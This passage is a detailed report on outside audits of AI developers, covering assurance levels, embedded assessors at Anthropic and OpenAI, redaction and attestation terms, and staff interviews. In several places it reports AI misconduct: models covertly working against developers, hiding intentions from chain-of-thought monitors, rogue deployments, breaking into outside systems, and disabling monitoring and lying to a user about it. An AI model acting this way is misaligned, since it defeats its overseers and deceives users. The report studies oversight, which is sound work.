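| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
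| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | Sloppy work; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not examined; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All relevant staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
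| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Staff at short notice, with rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for auditing the gap between policy and practice. At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on the company's own account of what its staff do. At AAL-2, they ask people in several departments how decisions are really made, compare the answers with records such as release checklists, and repeat some of the company's own tests. They might then be able to confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

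Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for developers of advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet. They suggested that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon, but they were very unsure.

The table shows only what Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to find, because nobody has tested the levels on companies whose faults were already known. Direct questions in the Bangladesh survey seem to have missed most of the sexual harassment, which is a reason for caution about AAL-2. At every level, auditors would also have to decide how to interpret a company's refusal to give access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst if the company has no good reason for refusing, with a fair process for settling disputes.

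### What METR asked for

METR is a non-profit that studies what advanced AI models can do and how they might escape human control. In July 2026 it set out how outsiders could investigate a model's behaviour after an incident. According to Tom's Guide, the investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

METR followed on 14 October with a more general proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

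A clean report would be easier to interpret than the *omnia bene* ("all is well") of a medieval register if the assessor disclosed the limits of its work. For example, an assessor might report that it interviewed twelve people, all chosen by the company, and that it asked for the incident log but never received it. Readers would then know how little to conclude from a clean result. Disclosing refusals would also give the company a stronger reason to grant access. But an assessor can list only the refusals it knows about, and it may never learn that a particular log exists.

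Prompt publication matters because developers release models so often that a report delayed by six months may describe systems nobody uses any more.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

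Anthropic withholds the architecture because assessors may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR keeps the team's work separate, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see it.

METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto these views but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This discourages excessive redaction more than a private right of appeal would, because readers learn of any disagreement.

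Most of Anthropic's assessors have weaker rights. The company has three tiers of assessor, and in October METR was the only organisation in the top one. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA reports that Anthropic would consider giving it more access once the review was finished.

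These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said the dispute is hard to settle because assessors may need information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property, such as how it trained a model, to judge the model's risks.

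### OpenAI's terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, each on a different subject. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length on his blog, thezvi.

Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's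 alignment tests, but may not tell the public what it finds about models used only inside the company. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI says assessors may receive resources including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This technical access goes well beyond AAL-1. But AAL-2 also calls for decision records and interviews across departments, and Mowshowitz points out that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest to doing so, because it and OpenAI plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, that would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

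| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models that might subvert control |
| Employees who may talk | Staff in general, with some subjects excluded | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
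| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
| Assessor's remedy | Can say whether a redaction was justified | Can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find it hard to tell which motive is behind a refusal, since the most damaging evidence about a model will often also contain trade secrets.

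Critics said OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an overpromise that the company was quietly walking back. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The agreements are described as a first phase, so assessors may get more access later. For now, the agreements cover four short projects with fixed subjects, which let assessors see much less than an employee can.

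### The attestation rule

Apollo accepted two restrictions on what it can learn from OpenAI employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names and ask for others later. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

The effect of a list depends on who is on it. In the hypothetical community of 40 with eight reluctant witnesses, an auditor who interviewed ten people at random had a 27% chance of hearing about the breach. If the organisation picked the ten, the chance would be 15% if only one of them was a witness and zero if none was. An organisation could lower the chance in this way without intending to. OpenAI, for example, might sensibly list the researchers who know most about the four claims and leave out a technician who happened to see something go wrong. The technician could still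 go to Apollo, but OpenAI would be involved from the start, which is likely to deter people who have something urgent to report.

Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

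There is a good argument for a rule against relying on employees' word alone, since employees can be wrong, especially about other people's work. Financial auditors follow a similar rule. But a medieval bishop inspecting a monastery decided for himself when to treat a disclosure as a finding, and other monks could confirm it. Apollo's published terms leave unclear whether three employees who independently describe the same event would be enough. If not, Apollo needs either documents or the company's agreement.

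Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo can publish without asking anyone. If they don't, or if the weekend falls outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, which reveals that somebody talked. If only three of the approved employees could have known, OpenAI has at least a one-in-three chance of guessing which one it was. The member in the earlier example rated the harm of retaliation at 100 and the benefit of correcting the breach at 20. If the engineer's ratings are the same, a one-in-three risk of identification gives an expected harm of 33, so the engineer would stay silent even if speaking were certain to fix the problem.

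Apollo could reduce this risk with the kind of noise that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend. It might ask OpenAI to attest to twenty statements about its monitoring, only one of which came from an employee. OpenAI would then have little idea which statement, if any, an employee had disclosed. The method takes more time, and it works only if Apollo asks such questions routinely, including in weeks when no employee has told it anything.

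The right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. Readers who learn that the company refused to attest to a statement about its monitoring will probably suspect that the statement was embarrassing. How strongly they suspect it will depend on how much Apollo can say about the subject without revealing what the employee told it.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Both developers chose their own assessors, which experts told Reuters threatened independence. Payment arrangements vary, and METR does not accept money from a company for an independent assessment, a policy it repeated when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. It can afford this because other funders committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Developers do give it access to models and let it use them for free.

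In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic itself says an evaluator should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but it still has a partnership to protect. Goodfire's position is also unusual. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

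METR's policy of refusing payment avoids one likely cause of the false reports in Gujarat, but some pressure remains. An assessor that publishes a harsh report may worry about being refused access next time, and METR could hardly do its work without access. Too few organisations can assess advanced AI models for random assignment to work quite as it did in Gujarat, but an outside body could still choose among them. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

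### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic accepts that its comparison between METR's team and resident bank examiners is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. Banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice, Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports and to leave some things unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was far more positive and hoped other developers would copy the arrangement.

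Krell is probably right that six people cannot read everything a large developer writes. They may get through more with the company's internal AI tools, but then a product of the company they are assessing would partly determine what they see.

Interviews are more manageable. If each of the six held five interviews a day, they could question everyone in a company of 3,000 in 100 working days, or about five months. That would leave no time for other work, including checking what people say. But they could interview a 40-person team in a day and a half. A small group of assessors could pick one team or one decision at random every month, question everyone involved, and compare the answers with the records. The assessors would learn little about the rest of the company, but nobody could be sure of being left out.

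Extra staff would not give METR the legal powers of a bank examiner, since its rights come from a voluntary agreement.

### What binds the companies

Leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, making voluntary commitments that include outside auditing. OpenAI said its four agreements support its promise under the accord to allow independent assessments of its safety controls.

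After the White House set deadlines on 3 December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, they may write the contracts without knowing what the auditors will need to see.

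Legislation has so far put more weight on publication and on testing models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to state, when they release a new model, how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks. The statute itself does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalised in July 2025, goes further by committing signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. These tests do not check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Homewood and colleagues note that the code's third draft recommended that companies assess this themselves.

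The laws also differ in the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover deliberate misuse and models that behave in unintended ways, while the European code covers both fully.

Governments can also act after an incident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into AI developers more broadly. Lawyers in a case like California's can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath, whether or not the company approves.

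## What outside reviews of AI developers have found

The embedded assessors have so far given the public little evidence. By early November 2026, METR had listed no report from its team inside Anthropic, and a month later OpenAI's four assessors had barely started work. But METR had been reviewing developers' claims about risk for over a year, with growing access to documents and staff. Journalists, former employees and the developers themselves have also reported conduct that seemed to fall short of written policy.

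Many of these cases concern Anthropic, probably because it publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders criticise them. As with the medieval registers, a long list of faults may partly reflect how closely somebody looked. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. It also defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable.

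### An answer that changed

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that this risk was very low and asked METR to criticise the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, samples of test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its policy's thresholds.

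METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Several assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Researchers read these notes for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for revealing bad intentions in its notes, the model may learn to leave them out without behaving any better.

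Anthropic first said that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have come from a miscommunication inside the company, not an intent to mislead. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident that a model with bad intentions would reveal them.

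METR learned this because it asked the company for details and somebody then checked a point that colleagues had taken for granted. It did not hear it from a confidential informant, and it could not have learned it from the draft report, which presumably rested on the same mistaken belief. Follow-up questions like this can correct honest mistakes, but a company that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer.

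To guard against misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. In the hypothetical community of 40 with eight reluctant witnesses, interviewing one randomly chosen member would reveal the breach 3% of the time. A knowledgeable volunteer is a better choice than a random member, but one interview is still very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

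METR also asked Anthropic to make its answers available to employees, which would have let anyone who spotted a mistake object. But employees who have read the official answers can no longer give independent accounts in interviews. A reviewer could avoid this problem by interviewing employees before the company shares its answers with them.

Only one of METR's follow-up questions was about compliance. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report, and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy relating to sabotage. The absence of reports is what one would expect whether staff had followed the policy or had seen a breach and kept quiet.

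METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI shortly before, when it tested GPT-5. OpenAI's answers were also self-reported. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), they made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

### Keeping the first version

METR's review of the pilot report went through several drafts, and Anthropic addressed many of the criticisms before either document was published. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. This process improved the risk report, but it also meant the public could not see everything Anthropic had originally got wrong.

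METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version dated 11 February and another of the revision Anthropic sent on 3 March. It also published two versions of its next review, and the first contained a criticism that was missing from the second.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and that there was therefore very little risk of it causing a catastrophe that way. Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of the company's tests of independent work for the results to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

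The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the most sceptical answer available, "unlikely", which was defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic messaged the other five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

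METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises almost every part of a survey of sixteen people. The answer "below 50%" covers any chance from zero to just under half, so the result would have looked just as reassuring if all sixteen had thought the chance was 45%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

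The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff saw ASL-4, the next safety level, in the title and read in the first line that their answers would help the company rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table whose heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own randomised trials with software developers also led it to doubt that people can judge how much AI helps with their work.

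Anthropic's follow-up was one-sided. People can misread a question in either direction, but if two of the eleven who chose "unlikely" had misunderstood it, nobody would have written to them. METR added that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it dropped this objection from the updated review.

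METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not do so, and it made no redactions.

The 16 staff presumably knew a lot about what the model could do, but their employer wrote the questions, knew who had given each answer, and decided which answers needed clarifying. An outside reviewer could have interviewed all 16 in two or three days. Even those interviews would have produced a forecast about a model rather than evidence of whether staff followed the company's rules.

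### Four companies at once

Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had approved the release of any of its non-public information.

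The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. The assessment also covered whole companies, which METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) calls a more promising way to assess the risk of misaligned AI than studying a single model when it is released. This approach should help with the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues warn about, because a company's riskiest system may be one it never releases.

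METR acknowledges that the exercise was not designed to hold companies firmly to account. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. If six companies had joined and two had left after seeing harsh private reports, the public would have read an assessment of the four with the most tolerable results, without knowing about the other two. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the option to leave silently gives a company bargaining power even if it stays, because METR has to consider how hard it can push before the company leaves.

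METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments, but it says it depends on strong working relationships with them. It says this was one reason it offered the silent exit, and that it also led METR to challenge redactions only when they seemed quite important and to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim, but only if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions. It disclosed redactions to readers only if it judged them highly relevant.

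### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

METR's access still varied considerably between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) describes a fairly light review based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review too, but did neither.

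Another METR team carried out a much deeper investigation into how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change came from using AI to do the research. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal documents and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to a METR passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR and Anthropic agreed beforehand on a wide scope for the interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

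METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

Staff reported a far more dramatic speed-up. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort, and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In interviews, which were more useful for explaining how the speed-up worked, staff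 told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and was not yet doing the research alone.

This investigation came closer than the earlier ones to checking conduct against a policy, because Anthropic had set itself a relevant threshold. Rodriguez describes this threshold in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to look into the claim.

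METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public version of the August report with a private version and other internal data, and said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

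An auditor would have to decide whether the threshold, as worded, counts faster progress from causes other than AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of doubling. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, the figure for AI alone could be from about 1.2 to 2.6. The wording had also changed recently, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the updated threshold for automated AI research in its list of policy changes. To find a breach, an auditor would have to show both that the threshold was crossed and that the promised safeguards were missing.

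Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is serious, but Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it an unusually strong interest in what people read about it. McCandlish promised the company would soon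 publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

### Gaps that outsiders found in public documents

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the same day that the current policy did not define ASL-4 in the way the company had promised.

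Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing the next level. The new policy did not include these in any detail.

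Both sides had a point. Anthropic had not broken the policy in force in May 2025, but it had removed a promise it made in 2023 instead of keeping it. The two sides also disagreed about how openly it had done so. The main list of versions on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal, but a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, showed it. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it could change its policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep itself accountable.

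Obsolete found the change by comparing an old document with a new one, which required no inside access. Interviews might have shown why Anthropic dropped the promise and whether anyone at the company objected.

The same article mentions two cases at other companies. Google DeepMind released its flagship model in 2025 without a safety report, took weeks to publish one, and gave few details in the first version. Outsiders can easily see that a report is late, but to call it a breach they need to know exactly what the company had promised. The Financial Times reported that the time OpenAI allowed for safety testing had shrunk from months to days. If a policy requires certain tests but sets no minimum time for them, staff can rush the work without breaking any rule. The dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards also depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework.

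Staff sometimes reveal a company's practice by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, which then began agreeing with almost anything users told it. A few days before the company withdrew the update, an employee boasted on social media that it was the fastest update they had ever shipped for that line of models.

Some staff speak out, usually after they have left. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that the problem lay in their culture, deeper than specific rules. Someone who wrote these reports would be an excellent interviewee for an auditor, since they would know which sentences were hard to justify. Robinson's public criticism was more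 general, so an auditor would still have to ask which commitment staff had failed to keep, and when.

### Gaps that developers disclosed themselves

Anthropic itself reported the largest gap with published figures, in August 2026. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms contractors used to give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Whether this broke the letter of the company's policy depends on whether its promises covered contractors, but it left a large gap in a safeguard that Anthropic treated as important.

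METR published two reviews of Anthropic and started a third during those eleven months. The reviews dealt with sabotage and automated research, and METR notes that it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Its reviewers therefore had no particular reason to ask about the filters. Engineers who ran the contractor platforms could perhaps have told an interviewer which traffic bypassed the filters. But if nobody had noticed the omission, interviews would not have uncovered it, while a test message sent through a contractor's account might have done so in minutes.

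Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models is a clearer example of something staff apparently did not know. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

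Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR's involvement had an effect before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to gather its records for someone else and noticed what was in them. The bishops' demand for accounts and charters may have worked similarly, since a prior who had to produce a document first had to find out whether it existed.

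When a company discloses its own gaps, it decides what to look for and what to publish, so outsiders learn only about the gaps it was willing to admit. Anthropic's disclosures were embarrassing and specific, which counts in their favour, but they do not show how many gaps other developers have found and not disclosed.

### What questioning staff added

No published review of an AI developer describes a breach of written policy that an employee revealed in a confidential interview. The most useful correction, about training pressure on the chain of thought, came from a follow-up question to the company. A journalist compared documents and found that the definition of ASL-4 was missing, and Anthropic found the fourth break-in by checking its own records.

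Outside reviews so far are not much evidence against interviews, because they have included so few. METR's first review included one independent interview, and its 2026 investigation included about fifteen. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees, fifteen would be one in 200. METR also chose its subjects mainly for technical reasons, and an interviewer who asks how quickly research is going will probably not hear about a skipped approval.

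Where METR did use what staff told it, the value depended heavily on the type of question. Staff were helpful when they described how they worked, for instance that they mostly used AI as an assistant. They were much less reliable when they estimated something nobody had measured, such as how many times faster they had become or what a model might do in three months. This is fairly encouraging for an audit of conduct, because staff can answer questions such as "Who approved this release?" or "Did you see the test results first?" by describing what happened, without making a forecast.

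### How few reviews checked compliance

METR's reviews were meant to assess risk. They touched on Anthropic's written policy, but none went through the company's commitments to check whether staff had kept them.

| METR review | Information from staff | Company's control over publication | Comparison with written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | Written answers, calls and one independent interview | Review before publication; no changes | One question, about reports of non-compliance |
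| Automated research, May 2026 | Summary of the company's survey of 16 | Veto; not used | Whether the evidence showed that a model was below a threshold |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Information supplied by the companies | Redaction of their own information; silent exit | None |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | None; internal report only | Veto and redaction; not used | None |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | About 15 interviews, plus company polls | Redaction; used heavily | Whether models had crossed a threshold |

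METR came closest to a compliance review in its two comparisons with a threshold. These concern the models' capabilities, which METR is well qualified to judge. A full review would also cover more ordinary matters, such as whether the right people approved a release, whether the promised safeguards were running on all traffic, and whether staff did the required tests on time. A Big Four accountant could check much of this with little knowledge of AI.

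Anthropic's current policy may also give a compliance reviewer less to check. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and redesigned the rest of the policy. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as a plan that the company can change at any time rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic does promise a risk report every three to six months, which anyone can verify. The policy also requires outside review of these reports in certain circumstances, and Anthropic says it will work towards seeking comprehensive public reviews.

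The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report on its own initiative. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not do so for the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic disclosed that the filters had been off.

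## Whether the method works where staff have different incentives

Bishops learned a good deal by questioning monks one at a time. The argument that an outside auditor could do the same at an AI developer rests on five premises:

1. Some members of staff know about the gap between policy and practice.
2. The auditor can question them alone.
3. They lose little by answering.
4. The auditor can test what they say and make use of it.
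5. Somebody can order the company to correct the fault.

The method works only when all five conditions hold at once. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about a third of the time.

### Who knows about the gap

Monks ate, slept and prayed in the same few buildings, so most of them would notice if half the monks skipped the early service. AI developers divide knowledge among their staff, partly to protect secrets. In a 2024 discussion on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a page on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee said that staff usually raised safety concerns in an open Slack channel. However, some compartmentalised work had private channels that the employee might not have access to.

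Some breaches may have no human witness. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. An auditor is more likely to find such a case in the logs than in an interview.

Suppose four people in a company of 3,000 know of a breach, and each would disclose it in a private interview with probability 0.15. An auditor who interviews 100 people at random has about a 2% chance of hearing about it. If all four belong to one team of 40 and the auditor interviews the whole team, the chance is about 48%, with fewer than half as many interviews. An auditor should therefore start from the written policy, work out which team has to carry out each commitment, and question everyone in that team. Auditors can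 fairly safely assume that staff know about the gap when they interview a well-chosen team, but not when they interview a random sample of the company.

### Questioning staff alone

A private conversation is no harder to arrange in an office than in a monastery, and the obstacles are mostly contractual. For example, Anthropic has let METR contact staff privately, while OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to.

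Keeping the conversation private afterwards is harder. Company calendars, laptops and messaging systems record who met whom, and an employer may also look at personal devices. In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their own phones during a leak investigation, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. An auditor could hold interviews face to face and ask the company to promise in writing not to search for traces of them.

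### What monks and AI staff have to lose

| | Monk | Employee of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares | Board and lodging, sometimes a small allowance | A salary, and often shares that may be worth millions |
| Length of commitment | Life, after several years of trial | No fixed term |
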